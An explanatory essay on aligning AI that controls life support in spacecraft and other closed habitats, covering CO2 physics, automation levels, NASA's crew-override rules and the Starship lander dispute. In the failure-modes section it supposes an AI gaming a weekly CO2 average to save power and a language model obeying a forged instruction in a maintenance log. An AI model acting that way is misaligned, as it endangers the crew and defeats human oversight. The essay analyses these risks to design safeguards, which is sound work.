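# Aligning AI that controls life support in closed human habitats

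## What life support does and how control over it is divided

A closed habitat is a sealed or isolated place whose occupants depend on machinery for air, heat or water and cannot leave at will. Submarines, space stations and crewed spacecraft are closed habitats. So is a polar station in winter, where the outside air is breathable but the cold can kill. The machinery is called life support, or in NASA's terms an "environmental control and life support system" (ECLSS).

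Software already runs much of a habitat's life support, mostly through simple control loops that hold a temperature or pressure steady. Engineers have wanted to give software a larger role since the 1960s, and AI systems that can plan and diagnose faults make this more practical. Crew, remote controllers and automation can each hold some authority over life support, meaning both the right and the practical ability to decide what the equipment does. An AI controller is aligned, as the term is used here, when its decisions serve the crew's survival and carry out legitimate instructions as the people giving them intended. How much authority it can safely hold depends heavily on physical facts, such as how quickly cabin air becomes unsafe to breathe.

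### What the machinery has to do

Engineers designing a cabin treat each person as a steady flow of gas, water and heat. NASA's *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (2018) gives the daily balance for an 82 kg astronaut. The astronaut takes in 0.816 kg of oxygen, 2.5 kg of water and about 1.5 kg of food, and gives off 1.04 kg of carbon dioxide, about 3.5 kg of water in breath, sweat and urine, a little solid waste, and 12 megajoules of heat, an average of roughly 140 watts.

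Life support has to supply what people consume and remove the waste they produce. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) describes several systems that share this work. Pressure control keeps oxygen, nitrogen and total pressure in range. Air revitalisation controls temperature, humidity and circulation, and removes carbon dioxide and trace contaminants given off by people, batteries and ageing equipment. Other equipment recovers water, manages waste and detects fire. Circulation matters because warm air does not rise in weightlessness, so exhaled breath can collect around a sleeping person's face unless a fan moves it.

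These functions depend on one another. A carbon dioxide scrubber needs power, cooling and dry air, and the power it uses is unavailable to other equipment. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary house, where the owner can run the furnace and the water heater together without thinking about it. On Mars, a person or a program has to work out the consequences of switching on each machine.

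### From the valve to mission control

The bottom layer of control is a sensor, a valve or heater, and a rule that connects them. A thermostat is the familiar case: it turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another. This is a feedback loop, because the heater changes the very temperature that the sensor then reads. Many machines use a finer rule, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It takes the error *e*, the gap between the measured value and the setpoint (the target), and computes a correction *u*:

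u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

A scrubber's fan speed might follow this rule, with a setpoint of 2.5 mmHg of carbon dioxide. (This field usually measures gas pressure in millimetres of mercury; 7.5 mmHg equals one kilopascal.) When an astronaut starts hard exercise and exhales carbon dioxide at about seven times the normal waking rate, the reading climbs to 2.9 mmHg. The first term speeds up the fan in proportion to the 0.4 mmHg gap, the second keeps adding speed while any gap remains, and the third responds to how quickly the reading is changing. Engineers tune the three constants so that the fan speed doesn't lag or swing back and forth.

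The controller one layer up runs a whole machine and also has to run sequences. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) describes how the main American scrubber on the International Space Station does this. Cabin air passes through a drying bed and then through zeolite, a mineral that traps carbon dioxide. Meanwhile, a second zeolite bed, already full, is sealed off from the cabin, and heat and the vacuum of space drive its gas overboard. When the working bed fills up, valves swap the two. A simple program can manage that, but some of those valves separate the crew's air from vacuum. Freezing them all in place would not make the system safe, because the working bed would fill and carbon dioxide removal would stop.

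Supervisory control is software that coordinates individual machines and changes their setpoints. *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) traces the idea through half a century of NASA plans. A 1966 General Dynamics design controlled pressure, temperature, oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity automatically, with manual overrides, and left start-up, shutdown and maintenance to people. In 1987 engineers demonstrated a hierarchy for a planned space station that split authority between the crew, an upper controller and the controllers of individual processes. NASA expected to use supervisory control on the International Space Station but found it infeasible in the early 1990s. In 2006 it dropped a requirement that the station's water system automatically detect, isolate and recover from faults, because this was too hard to build. Breakdowns in orbit led the agency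 to focus on more reliable machines rather than more sophisticated coordination.

If AI comes to life support, Jones expects it to come from general progress in AI rather than from space research. Carmakers have refined automation over tens of millions of vehicles, whereas the station has a single working life-support system that engineers can barely reach. Jones's expectation seems right, and it means the controller will have very little operating history in life support when a crew first depends on it.

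The crew and the remote controllers are the remaining layers of control. NASA's current standard for crewed spacecraft (NASA, 2026) requires both local and remote control of cabin pressure, humidity, temperature, ventilation and oxygen. Remote control is useful because an empty vehicle needs breathable air before anyone boards it. It also allows someone outside the cabin, or something posing as a person, to change what the crew breathes.

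### How long the crew has when the scrubber stops

The time to effect is the time between a fault or wrong command and serious harm to the crew, and it varies enormously between functions. Carbon dioxide is a good example because the arithmetic is short.

Take four people in 90 cubic metres of air at 22 °C, each exhaling 1 kg of carbon dioxide a day, and suppose removal stops. Four kilograms of the gas, at 44 grams per mole, come to about 91 moles. The ideal gas law turns that into a pressure rise:

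ΔP = nRT/V = (91 × 8.314 × 295) / 90 ≈ 2,480 Pa

The partial pressure of carbon dioxide (its share of the total pressure) rises by about 2.5 kPa a day, or 0.77 mmHg an hour.

The assumed 1 kg is close to NASA's figure of 1.04 kg, which would give 2.6 kPa a day. *Developing a Daily Metabolic Rate Profile for Human Exploration Missions* (Ewert, Downs and Keener, 2021) revised NASA's figure to between 1.01 and 1.08 kg, depending on how long the astronaut exercises. Body size matters more. The paper modelled a range from 0.69 kg for a small astronaut to 1.31 kg for a very large and fit one, so four people at either extreme would produce 1.7 or 3.2 kPa a day.

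NASA limits carbon dioxide to 3 mmHg, averaged over one hour, in normal operation, and leaves emergency limits to each programme. It has also removed the gas from its list of maximum concentrations for airborne contaminants, preferring to manage it by its expected effects on health and performance. The best guide to what counts as an emergency is the set of space station flight rules that NASA reproduced in 2018. The times in the table are measured from when the cabin is already at 3 mmHg.

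| Carbon dioxide | What the limit or rule requires | Hours after removal stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mmHg (0.4 kPa) | Limit for normal operation | 0 |
| 7.6 mmHg (1.0 kPa) | Crew and controllers must bring the level down | 6 |
| 10 mmHg (1.3 kPa) | Immediate action; no more than 8 hours' exposure | 9 |
| 15 mmHg (2.0 kPa) | Emergency; action takes the highest priority | 15½ |
| 20 mmHg (2.7 kPa) | Top of the emergency band | 22 |

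Oxygen falls at nearly the same rate as carbon dioxide rises. Four people consume 0.816 kg each per day, or 102 moles in total, which lowers oxygen's partial pressure by about 2.8 kPa. An Earth-like cabin starts with around 21.2 kPa of oxygen, so a day's breathing removes only an eighth of it but multiplies the carbon dioxide sevenfold. NASA puts the first measurable impairment from low oxygen at 18.6 kPa, which this crew would reach after about 22 hours. They would reach the range NASA allows for no longer than an hour, 17.2 to 15.2 kPa, after 35 to 52 hours. By the time low oxygen begins to affect them, carbon dioxide has already passed through the whole emergency band. Oxygen falls this way only if its supply fails too. If the supply kept running, the carbon dioxide would still put the crew in serious trouble.

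The calculation overstates how much time the crew has, for two reasons. It assumes the air is perfectly mixed, but mixing is poor once the fans stop. It also assumes 22.5 cubic metres per person, while NASA's planning figure for a lunar lander is 3.54 cubic metres of free space. At that volume, carbon dioxide climbs from 3 to 15 mmHg in about two and a half hours.

It is less certain whether the crew could still think clearly as carbon dioxide rises. The 2018 document records astronauts reporting missed procedure steps at only 2.7 to 3 mmHg, but NASA cites three ground studies, one of them with submariners, that found no loss of decision-making or cognition at the levels spacecraft and submarines normally maintain. For ordinary operation, the controlled studies deserve more weight than the self-reports. They provide little reassurance about 15 mmHg, the level at which a crew would be trying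 to diagnose a failed scrubber.

Other functions allow very different amounts of time to respond when something goes wrong. NASA allows cabin pressure to change by up to 13.5 psi a minute. A wrong command that vented the cabin at that rate would take it from sea-level pressure, 14.7 psi, to the 5 psi minimum in about 43 seconds. A water processor failure might leave days to respond if some water is stored.

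### Why "off" is not a safe state

A safe state is a condition in which a system can be left without harm to anyone. A factory robot reaches one by stopping. Switching off the life support plant in a closed habitat does not produce a safe state, because it leaves the occupants with only the limited time shown in the table above. This is a problem for much thinking about AI safety, which assumes that a system can be safely stopped and treats the off switch as the last line of defence.

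The Soviet spacecraft Soyuz 23 shows how this can happen through a series of reasonable steps. In October 1976, as NASA recounts, its automatic docking system failed as it approached the Salyut 5 station. The cosmonauts had less than two days of battery left and had missed that day's chance to land, so they powered systems down. They landed on Lake Tengiz in the dark during a blizzard and stayed in the capsule with its systems off to save power. At first, a valve above the waterline let in air. Then salt water shorted the sensors, which released the secondary parachutes. A parachute filled with water and dragged the capsule under, and the ventilation had to be closed to keep water out. Rescuers found the crew alive but incapacitated by carbon dioxide.

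The nearest thing to a safe state in a habitat is a reduced life support system that is still running. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in April 1970, three astronauts spent four days in a lunar module stocked for two people for two days. Like the Soyuz 23 crew, they cut power to the minimum, but they kept scrubbing the air. Carbon dioxide reached 14.9 mmHg, then fell to 1 mmHg after they used plastic bags, duct tape and a suit hose to adapt spare cartridges of the wrong shape. Apollo 13 stayed above what NASA's planners call the "keep alive" level of power, which any crewed mission needs, while Soyuz 23 dropped below it.

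Switching off the AI that supervises a life support plant does not necessarily switch off the plant. If the AI only adjusts setpoints, the lower control loops keep working at the last values they received, which may be good enough for hours. But Jones notes that a central computer may also take over functions from the lower controllers and replace them, in which case switching off the computer stops those loops too. The safety of a shutdown switch therefore depends on which controls keep working after it is used, so the switch cannot serve as the main protection by itself.

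An override, an action by which a person takes precedence over the automation, must also leave that person in control of a working plant. NASA's general rule on crew override is in dispute over the Starship lunar lander, but a narrower requirement in the NASA standard illustrates this well. A crew member whose ears hurt during a commanded pressure change must be able to pause it. The system must stop within 1 psi of the pause command, and the crew member must then be able to raise or lower the pressure, because stopping alone would leave them at the pressure that caused the pain.

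### Levels of automation

Between full manual control and full automation lie many arrangements. The standard way to describe them comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in a 1978 report on undersea teleoperators (remotely operated underwater machines) set out ten levels. In paraphrase:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The computer lists the options |
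| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if it so decides |
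| 10 | The computer acts and ignores the person |

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this in 2000. They pointed out that a single number is too coarse, because a system can automate four separate things to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A cabin might have fully automatic carbon dioxide sensors and trend analysis, a computer that only recommends when to switch to a spare scrubber, and valves that then move by themselves.

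The right level of automation depends on time to effect, so it has to be chosen for each function rather than for the habitat as a whole. At level 6, a ten-minute veto window before a scrubber changeover adds about 0.13 mmHg of carbon dioxide to the air in the worked example, which is negligible. The same delay before closing a hatch on a fast leak could kill everyone.

Dorais and colleagues wanted the level of autonomy to change while the system runs. NASA has tried this design, called adjustable autonomy, in ground tests. Dorais and colleagues' list of what a "level" can mean includes when the software overrides the person, which the ten-step scale leaves out. Their example is a rover that refuses a command that would harm it. In a cabin, the question is whether the software may refuse a fatal command from an astronaut, who may be confused by bad air.

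### Three ways an AI controller can fail its crew

Whatever causes a bad decision, the crew may see the same result, a carbon dioxide reading that rises or that fails to rise when it should. The causes still need to be distinguished, because a safeguard against one can be useless or harmful against another.

A controller can pursue the wrong objective. NASA reports that keeping the risk of headache below 1% requires a seven-day average carbon dioxide pressure under 2.5 mmHg. Suppose designers gave an AI that average as its target and asked it to save power. It could hold the cabin at 1.25 mmHg for six days, let the pressure rise to 10 mmHg on the seventh, and still meet the target. The crew would spend that day at a level that calls for immediate action under the station's rules. The one-hour average in NASA's standard rules out this strategy. A crew that notices the rise can also override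 the AI, provided the override works.

A controller may also have a sound objective but wrong information about the situation. Fixed sensors miss local pockets of carbon dioxide, so an AI might slow the fans while someone sleeping a few metres from the nearest sensor breathes stale air. An override helps much less here than with a faulty objective, because people reading the same display share the same error. Symptoms are also an unreliable check, because shifts in body fluid during weightlessness cause headaches much like those from carbon dioxide. A separate measurement from an instrument that does not feed the controller does help.

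In the remaining failure, the controller understands the cabin correctly but obeys an instruction that is forged, out of date, or from someone with no authority to give it. A language model might even treat a stray sentence in a maintenance log as an instruction. Making the AI more deferential to overrides makes this failure worse. An interlock, which blocks a dangerous command no matter who gives it, works better, but it can also block a necessary command. For example, an interlock that never let anyone close a cabin's ventilation would stop a forged command to close it, but closing the ventilation kept lake water out of Soyuz 23.

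### How far away safety is

"No way out" is a matter of degree, best measured by comparing the time needed to reach safety with the time to effect. A submarine may be minutes from fresh air when it is near the surface, but not when it is under thick ice. In a large station, the first refuge may be the next module. Under the flight rules, astronauts put on breathing devices and leave the affected area if those run out.

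At the next degree of remoteness, a crew is days from safety. NASA distinguishes missions with a short-term abort option, such as those in low Earth orbit or to the Moon, from missions without one, such as those to Mars. Even a short-term abort can take days. A crew on the lunar surface could lift off at once, but Apollo 13 needed four days to get home. The cabin in the worked example reaches an emergency in about 15 hours, so its crew would have to make the air safe again during the trip home.

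Crews wintering in Antarctica or travelling to Mars are isolated for months. In the Mars mission plan that Dorais and colleagues used, the crew travels for 150 days, stays for 619 and takes 110 to return. A question to Earth and its answer can take 40 minutes. If a scrubber broke, carbon dioxide in the example cabin would rise by only about half a millimetre of mercury in that time, so engineers on Earth could still help. With a fast leak, their first reply would come far too late.

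## NASA's rule on crew override and the dispute over the Starship lander

NASA requires that astronauts be able to override the automation that runs their spacecraft, with one exception. The rule is one of about thirty requirements for human-rating, the certification that a space system is fit to carry people, which NASA's Administrator must grant before the first crewed flight. These requirements were a chapter of NPR 8705.2, the document that governs the certification process, until December 2023, when NASA moved them unchanged into a separate technical standard, NASA-STD-8719.29. NASA deferred many of its engineers' comments to a later revision, which should fit the rules to its Moon and Mars plans and its commercial partnerships (NASA, 2023). The page on crew override in NASA's software handbook lists only the original version of the standard.

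NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's lunar lander, a version of its Starship rocket, meets one of the requirements. The dispute is about flying the lander, but the same set of rules would apply to an AI that ran its air supply.

### Slips, software faults and lost contact with Earth

Clause 4.3.3 requires the spacecraft to tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator without a catastrophe, which NASA defines as a death, a permanent disability, or the loss of a major part of the spacecraft that could lead to either. "Operator" includes control centre staff as well as astronauts. Designers must show compliance through a human error analysis, a systematic search for the mistakes people could make and their effects. Clause 4.3.4 extends the protection to a spacecraft in which something has already failed.

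The word "inadvertent" plainly covers an astronaut who brushes against the switch for a scrubber fan, but probably not one who misreads a display and turns the fan off on purpose. It is also unclear how the clause would apply to a command that someone gives deliberately while believing the equipment is disconnected, as Russian investigators alleged after the fatal gas release aboard the submarine Nerpa in 2008.

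Clause 4.3.5 is the closest the standard comes to a rule about misbehaving AI. It requires the spacecraft to have a way to mitigate hazardous behaviour by critical software, including wrong outputs, wherever that behaviour would be catastrophic. NASA reasons that designers should prevent such behaviour and make it less likely, but that with complex software it is "very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior". Testing alone is therefore not enough. The choice of protection depends on the phase of flight and how soon the behaviour would take effect. An alarm and a manual switch might be enough for a slow rise in carbon dioxide, while a command that vents the cabin would need a barrier that works automatically.

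Two neighbouring clauses limit what designers may count as protection. Under 4.3.2, emergency equipment such as breathing masks does not count towards the required failure tolerance, because it only deals with a hazard that has already arisen. A designer therefore could not use masks to justify an unreliable air controller. In its notes on 4.3.1, NASA warns that a backup of the same design may be useless when a system fails because of conditions that nobody anticipated. Two copies of the same AI model would be a poor safeguard, since both would be likely to misjudge the same situation. A simple controller with its own sensors and power cable would be a better one.

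Clause 4.3.9 covers the loss of contact with Earth. It requires the spacecraft to be able to carry out, without help from the ground, any function whose loss would be catastrophic. NASA calls this "autonomous operation", but it uses "autonomous" to mean independent of Earth and "automated" to mean controlled by a machine, so an astronaut running the scrubber by hand would satisfy the clause.

The software handbook sets a much harder condition. According to NASA's *HR-39*, the handbook page on this clause, designers should also consider a crew that is absent or incapacitated, and the system must then be able to "safe itself" without crew or ground. A life support system has to keep running to do that. The handbook is guidance, so only the standard's narrower wording binds a programme. But a designer who follows the handbook has to build automation that can run the cabin without any human and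 still let the crew overrule it.

### What the crew and the ground can command

Clause 4.4.1 requires that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft and its subsystems wherever this is necessary for the mission, would prevent a catastrophe, or would prevent an abort (an early return to Earth). NASA lets each programme decide how detailed that control should be. Designers could let the crew operate any valve that a computer can, but nobody could usefully operate each valve that meters propellant into an engine, so a throttle can move them together. In a cabin, the equivalent might be one control that puts the spare scrubber into service and moves all its valves in the right order.

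The override rule, clause 4.4.2, requires that the crew be able to manually override "higher level software control and automation" when the change to manual control will not cause a catastrophe. NASA's examples are an automated abort, a change of configuration and a change of mode. NASA considers this capability already implied by its other requirements, but states it separately because top-level software is so critical. Supervisory control of life support fits this description well, since an AI that decides which scrubber runs or which oxygen setpoint the cabin holds is changing configurations and modes.

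Clause 4.4.3 gives people outside the spacecraft the ability to monitor and control it remotely, under the same three conditions as 4.4.1. Remote control is needed when the crew is busy or has moved to another vehicle. NASA does not require continuous communication for this.

None of these clauses establishes whether the crew or ground control has priority. Clause 4.4.2 gives the crew priority over the automation, but if an astronaut raises the oxygen setpoint and a flight controller lowers it again, the standard doesn't specify which command should stand. An AI that received both commands would need a rule from another source.

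Clause 4.5.1, which covers manual flying, is stricter. The crew must be able to control the flight path and attitude (the direction the spacecraft points) in every phase of flight except the atmospheric part of a launch from Earth, roughly the first 100,000 feet. During that part, a small departure from the planned path can break the vehicle, and manual control adds nothing if the crew can only follow the computer's guidance. NASA prefers an independent flight control system that bypasses the failed one. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command any path the vehicle can fly. Choosing from a menu of options generated by the guidance software does not count as manual control. The crew also needs displays, instruments or windows good enough to fly by, which the programme must test in a cockpit.

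### The exception for a dangerous handover

The exception in 4.4.2 is basically sensible, because interrupting some processes would destroy the spacecraft. But it applies only when the transition to manual control would be catastrophic. If an astronaut takes over a healthy scrubber and then runs it badly for a day, the transition itself was harmless, so the exception doesn't apply and the crew keeps the power to make that mistake. An AI might also be about to kill the crew in a situation where taking over would kill them too. Clause 4.4.2 then requires no override, and any protection has to come from 4.3.5, for example through an interlock.

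NASA also doesn't specify who decides, in the moment, that a handover is too dangerous. The programme and the Technical Authorities, officials whose funding is independent of the projects they oversee, decide how to implement the clause and record this in the certification plan, so engineers settle the exception in advance. The standard does not describe, or clearly permit, an AI judging during flight that a particular astronaut's takeover would be disastrous and refusing it.

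Designers could create the conditions for the exception themselves. Handing a lander to the crew would be catastrophic if it had no usable manual controls, and so would handing over a life support plant with no valve position display. Clause 4.4.1 partly guards against this because it requires crew control wherever that would prevent a catastrophe, regardless of the existing design.

Engineers can often make a dangerous handover safe. If an astronaut took over the space station's scrubber while it was swapping beds, and the valves stopped where they were, cabin air might leak into space. The scrubber could instead accept the override at once, move its valves to the nearest position that seals the cabin from vacuum, and then give the astronaut control. This would delay the handover by only a few seconds.

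Launch aborts show another way to divide authority. NASA requires the spacecraft to start an abort automatically when it detects that its rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because people would react too slowly. The crew and ground control must each be able to start one as well, since they may have information that the automatic system lacks. The override rule covers stopping an automatic abort. A habitat could copy this arrangement by letting the crew, ground control and the AI each start a backup scrubber, and making it much harder for any of them to switch off the last one running.

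### When an override lowers risk

Whether a particular override makes the crew safer depends on how often the automation and the crew are each wrong. When a decision is needed, the automation takes the wrong action with probability *p*. If it does, the crew notices and corrects the error with probability *c*. If the automation is right, the crew wrongly intervenes with probability *f*.

Without an override, the chance of a harmful outcome is simply *p*. With one, the crew removes some of the automation's errors and adds some of its own:

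risk with override = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

This is smaller than *p* exactly when

p·c > (1 − p)·f

The chance that the automation is wrong and the crew corrects it must be greater than the chance that the automation is right and the crew wrongly intervenes.

The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from any spacecraft. Suppose the automation is wrong once in 1,000 demands and the crew corrects 80% of those errors. The calculation assumes that an uncorrected automation error and a wrong intervention do equal harm. Over a million demands:

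| Arrangement | Automation errors left standing | Wrong interventions | Total harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Override; crew wrongly intervenes in 1 of 500 correct actions | 200 | 1,998 | 2,198 |
| Override; crew wrongly intervenes in 1 of 5,000 correct actions | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The override more than doubles the risk with the more error-prone crew, even though that crew catches four out of five errors, but cuts it by 60% with the more careful crew. The risk stays the same if the crew wrongly intervenes in about one of every 1,250 correct actions. Wrong interventions matter this much because the automation is nearly always right, so the crew has about a thousand chances to override a correct decision for every chance to fix an error.

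Better automation makes the condition harder to meet. If the software were wrong only once in 100,000 demands, the crew could intervene wrongly at most once in 125,000. This is the best general argument for removing human override, and it applies to AI as much as to any other controller.

The argument is weaker than it looks for life support, where wrong interventions and uncorrected errors usually don't do equal harm. An astronaut who wrongly stops a scrubber for an hour adds less than 1 mmHg of carbon dioxide to a cabin of the size used earlier, and can restart it. An uncorrected automation error may go on for a day. If a wrong intervention does a tenth as much harm as an uncorrected error, even the crew that intervenes wrongly once in 500 times reduces the total from 1,000 to the equivalent of about 400. In this example, making interventions easy to reverse helps as much as making the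 crew ten times more careful.

It is also hard to know *p* for an AI. The figure of one in 1,000 assumes that errors are scattered and independent, like valve failures, but an AI with a faulty objective could be wrong repeatedly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a controller has a hidden flaw that makes it wrong on one demand in ten. That possibility alone doubles the average error rate, from about 0.001 to 0.002, and roughly doubles the tolerable number of wrong interventions by the crew. A new AI controller also lacks the long record of correct decisions that would justify removing the override.

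### What the Inspector General found

NASA is paying two companies to build landers for Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. SpaceX won its contract in 2021, and Blue Origin won one in 2023 for a smaller lander called Blue Moon. The companies own their landers and NASA buys the landing as a service, though it remains responsible for the crew's safety. *NASA’s Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* summarises a report on the programme that NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, published on 10 March 2026.

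NASA holds that the crew must be able to take manual control in all phases of flight, including the descent to the Moon. It disagrees with SpaceX about whether Starship meets the intent of that requirement. The report, as ArcaMax quotes it, describes manual control as "part of an essential crew survival strategy". Clause 4.5.1 exempts only launch through the Earth's atmosphere, so a lander that the crew could not fly manually would need a waiver.

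The disagreement was getting worse at the time of the audit. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes the auditors' finding that NASA's own tracking of the manual control risk showed "a worsening trend". They were especially concerned about the critical design review, when a design becomes largely fixed. Without a solution by then, automation might become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to make expensive late changes. The auditors judged that this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver to protect its schedule. Blue Origin was not in open disagreement with NASA, but it had not yet made the key decisions about manual control on Blue Moon, so there was no finished design to assess.

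The report's other findings show that the crew would have few backups if a landing went wrong. Starship is 171 feet tall, and its cabin is near the top. As Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) explains, astronauts will ride an elevator about 115 feet down to the surface, and if it fails while they are outside, they have no other way back in. NASA's standard calls for the ability to tolerate at least one potentially catastrophic failure. SpaceX is building redundant mechanisms into the elevator, while NASA tracks it as a top risk and is working with the company on another way in. The terrain is also a danger, because slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees and NASA's requirement for tilt is only 8 degrees. A lander on a steeper slope could tip over, or stay upright with a hatch that no longer worked properly.

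NASA has no means of rescuing a crew stranded on the Moon or in space, and Flying reports that it ruled out such a capability. According to ArcaMax, the analyses of crew survival also did not consider how astronauts would stay alive for an extended period after an immediate threat had passed. That depends mainly on life support, because astronauts who survive a bad landing still need oxygen and a working scrubber until they leave the surface.

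The test plan also leaves a gap. Neither company has to include the life support system or the airlock on its uncrewed demonstration landing, and SpaceX does not have to include the elevator. SpacePolicyOnline reports the auditors' concern that NASA will lose the chance to see how lunar dust affects the life support equipment. During Apollo, dust stuck to seals and clogged filters. NASA officials replied that they had made a careful choice based on risk, cost and schedule. That may be true, but the equipment could then be exposed to lunar dust for the first time while a crew is relying on it to breathe.

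The Inspector General made five recommendations, three of them about managing the contracts. The other two, on safety, were that NASA should review the manual control waiver it gave SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule for lessons that apply to the landers, and update the survival analyses. NASA accepted both, and disagreed only over a contract clause on the use of government resources. The recommendation on manual control is rather mild, given the finding, because it commits NASA to study an earlier waiver but would not prevent a new one.

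### The case for an automatic landing

SpaceX does not appear to have explained its reasons publicly. The best evidence for its view is the performance of its vehicles, beginning with Crew Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA and SpaceX also argued about that capsule's touchscreen controls and reached a compromise, according to The Silicon Graybeard's *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026), a blog post about the report. Crew Dragon flew with a waiver from part of the manual control requirement. SpaceX could reasonably say that NASA has accepted this kind of argument before.

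On 14 November 2026 a Starship returned from orbit, slowed down, turned upright and descended between two mechanical arms on its launch tower, which caught it. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, describes this as the first catch of a Starship after an orbital flight. Such a precise landing with no one aboard makes it hard to argue that manual piloting is essential. The formula for override risk supports the same conclusion. If automatic landings become very reliable, an astronaut who rarely flies a 171-foot vehicle by hand and has seconds to decide might well cause more accidents than they prevent.

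The same launch also provided a counterargument. The booster that had lifted Starship lost its engines too early on the way back. Its guidance system detected that it was out of position for a catch and diverted it towards the Gulf of Mexico, where it exploded. Diverting was a good choice, but it was possible only because there was empty water to aim for and nobody was on board. A lander in trouble over the Moon would have to return to orbit or find safe ground. NASA requires that a lander be able to abort its descent without help from Earth, and the goal is for this to be possible throughout the descent.

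Crew Dragon is also a weaker precedent than it seems. SpaceX had flown a cargo version for years before the capsule carried people, and the auditors pointed out that the lunar Starship will have no such history. A catch on Earth, at a prepared tower whose exact position the computer has, is limited evidence that Starship can land on dusty, sloping terrain.

On the other side, The Space Review reports, the Inspector General's auditors point out that Apollo crews used backup manual control on all six landings. This is good evidence that pilots wanted manual control and could use it, but weaker evidence that they needed it, since nobody knows how the landings would have ended under automatic control. The best-known case, Apollo 11, supports the auditors. Neil Armstrong took over because the computer was steering towards a crater surrounded by boulders, which it could not detect. A modern lander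 can carry sensors to detect such hazards. How much a pilot would add then depends on how often the sensors miss something that a person would notice through a window or on a video display.

For the first landings, NASA has the better argument. Its threshold for the risk of losing the crew is about 1 in 40 for the lunar part of the mission, which implies that it expects the early flights to be far from routine. The automation's error rate on the Moon is unknown. NASA could waive the rule later, once uncrewed landings had given some idea of that rate, but adding manual controls later would be far harder if they were left out of the design.

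### The position in December 2026

The dispute was still open in May 2026, when NASA's Office of Inspector General again described it in the present tense in *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon*. The Journal of Space Commerce reported that Starship's critical design review had moved to August 2026. Neither NASA nor SpaceX seems to have announced since then whether the review took place or what was decided about manual control.

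NASA has meanwhile changed Artemis III from the first landing to a 2027 test of the Orion crew capsule with both landers in Earth orbit. In *NASA'S Human Landing System*, Creech, NASA's manager for the landers, gives early 2028 for the first landing and late 2028 for the second, and leaves open which lander will be used first. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026), the agency said in October that it would choose only after testing showed which lander was the obvious choice. Leaving the choice open gives NASA some leverage over SpaceX on manual control, but a shortage of time before 2028 would also make a waiver more tempting.

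### From flying to air

The dispute is about flying the lander, and neither the Inspector General nor NASA has suggested that Starship's crew would be unable to override its life support. A landing takes minutes and nobody can pause it. A pilot who takes over has to fly well immediately, which is why clause 4.5.2 requires handling qualities of the standard that military aircraft meet. Most life support faults leave the crew time to check a second instrument, consult ground control and undo a mistake. The case for crew override is therefore stronger for life support than for landing, except in fast events such as a leak.

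Some of the dispute does apply to life support. The crew's authority depends on hardware that engineers choose years before the flight, so once the design review has passed, the crew may have a right to override but no controls to do it with. An AI that offered the crew three ways to deal with a failing scrubber would be giving them the kind of menu that NASA refuses to accept as manual flight. No clause explicitly applies that test to life support, but one should. The crew needs a way to control the fans and valves that doesn't pass through the AI, and readings that the AI has not selected or summarised. The argument about Crew Dragon's history also applies, because Jones expects AI to reach life support from other industries, and a supplier may cite an excellent record in buildings or factories as a reason to leave out the manual controls. That record would be weak evidence of how the AI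 would perform in a habitat, just as tower catches are weak evidence of how a lander would perform on a lunar slope.

### The station's rules for computers that control hazards

NASA's human-rating standard describes what a crew must be able to do and leaves much of the software design to other documents. The main one for the International Space Station is SSP 50038, *Computer-Based Control System Safety Requirements*. It separates functions that must work, such as removing carbon dioxide, from functions that must not work at the wrong time, such as opening a valve to vacuum. Designers protect the first kind mostly with backups and the second with several inhibits, which are independent barriers arranged so that one computer fault cannot remove them all.

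The software rules require a computer to start up in a known safe state and return to one when it detects an anomaly. It must reject out-of-sequence commands if the wrong order could be hazardous, and distinguish valid inputs from invalid ones. An operator who wants to override it must take at least two independent actions. This last rule lowers *f* while reducing *c* only slightly, because a person who means to intervene can easily take a second step, while accidental contact is unlikely to trigger both. It doesn't stop an operator who is determined to override the computer but wrong to do so.

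These rules suit software whose possible states engineers can list, which they can't do for an AI model that reasons in language. For such a model, "return to a known safe state" has no clear meaning beyond restarting it and hoping that the lower controllers keep the cabin stable in the meantime. Checks on inputs have a similar weakness. A forged instruction in a maintenance log can be correctly formatted, so checking its format wouldn't reveal that its writer had no authority.

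Neural networks are also hard to test adequately. For the functions that keep a crew alive, the handbook page on clause 4.3.9 calls for tests that exercise all of the safety-critical code and meet a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. This works well for a program that opens a valve if the pressure is low and the hatch is shut. But a neural network's code is mostly repeated arithmetic, which a handful of inputs may exercise completely, while its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. A network could therefore pass the test in full and still do something dangerous when given an input that wasn't tested.

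Engineers can get around part of this by keeping the AI out of the hazard controls. The AI would request a new setpoint or a change of scrubber, and a small conventional program, built and tested under the station's rules, would check the request against fixed limits before carrying it out. The program would stop the AI from venting the cabin, whatever the AI believed or whoever had instructed it, but would still carry out a wrong request that was within the limits, such as a fan speed that left a sleeping astronaut in a pocket of stale air.

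## Ground control, false alarms and escape on the International Space Station

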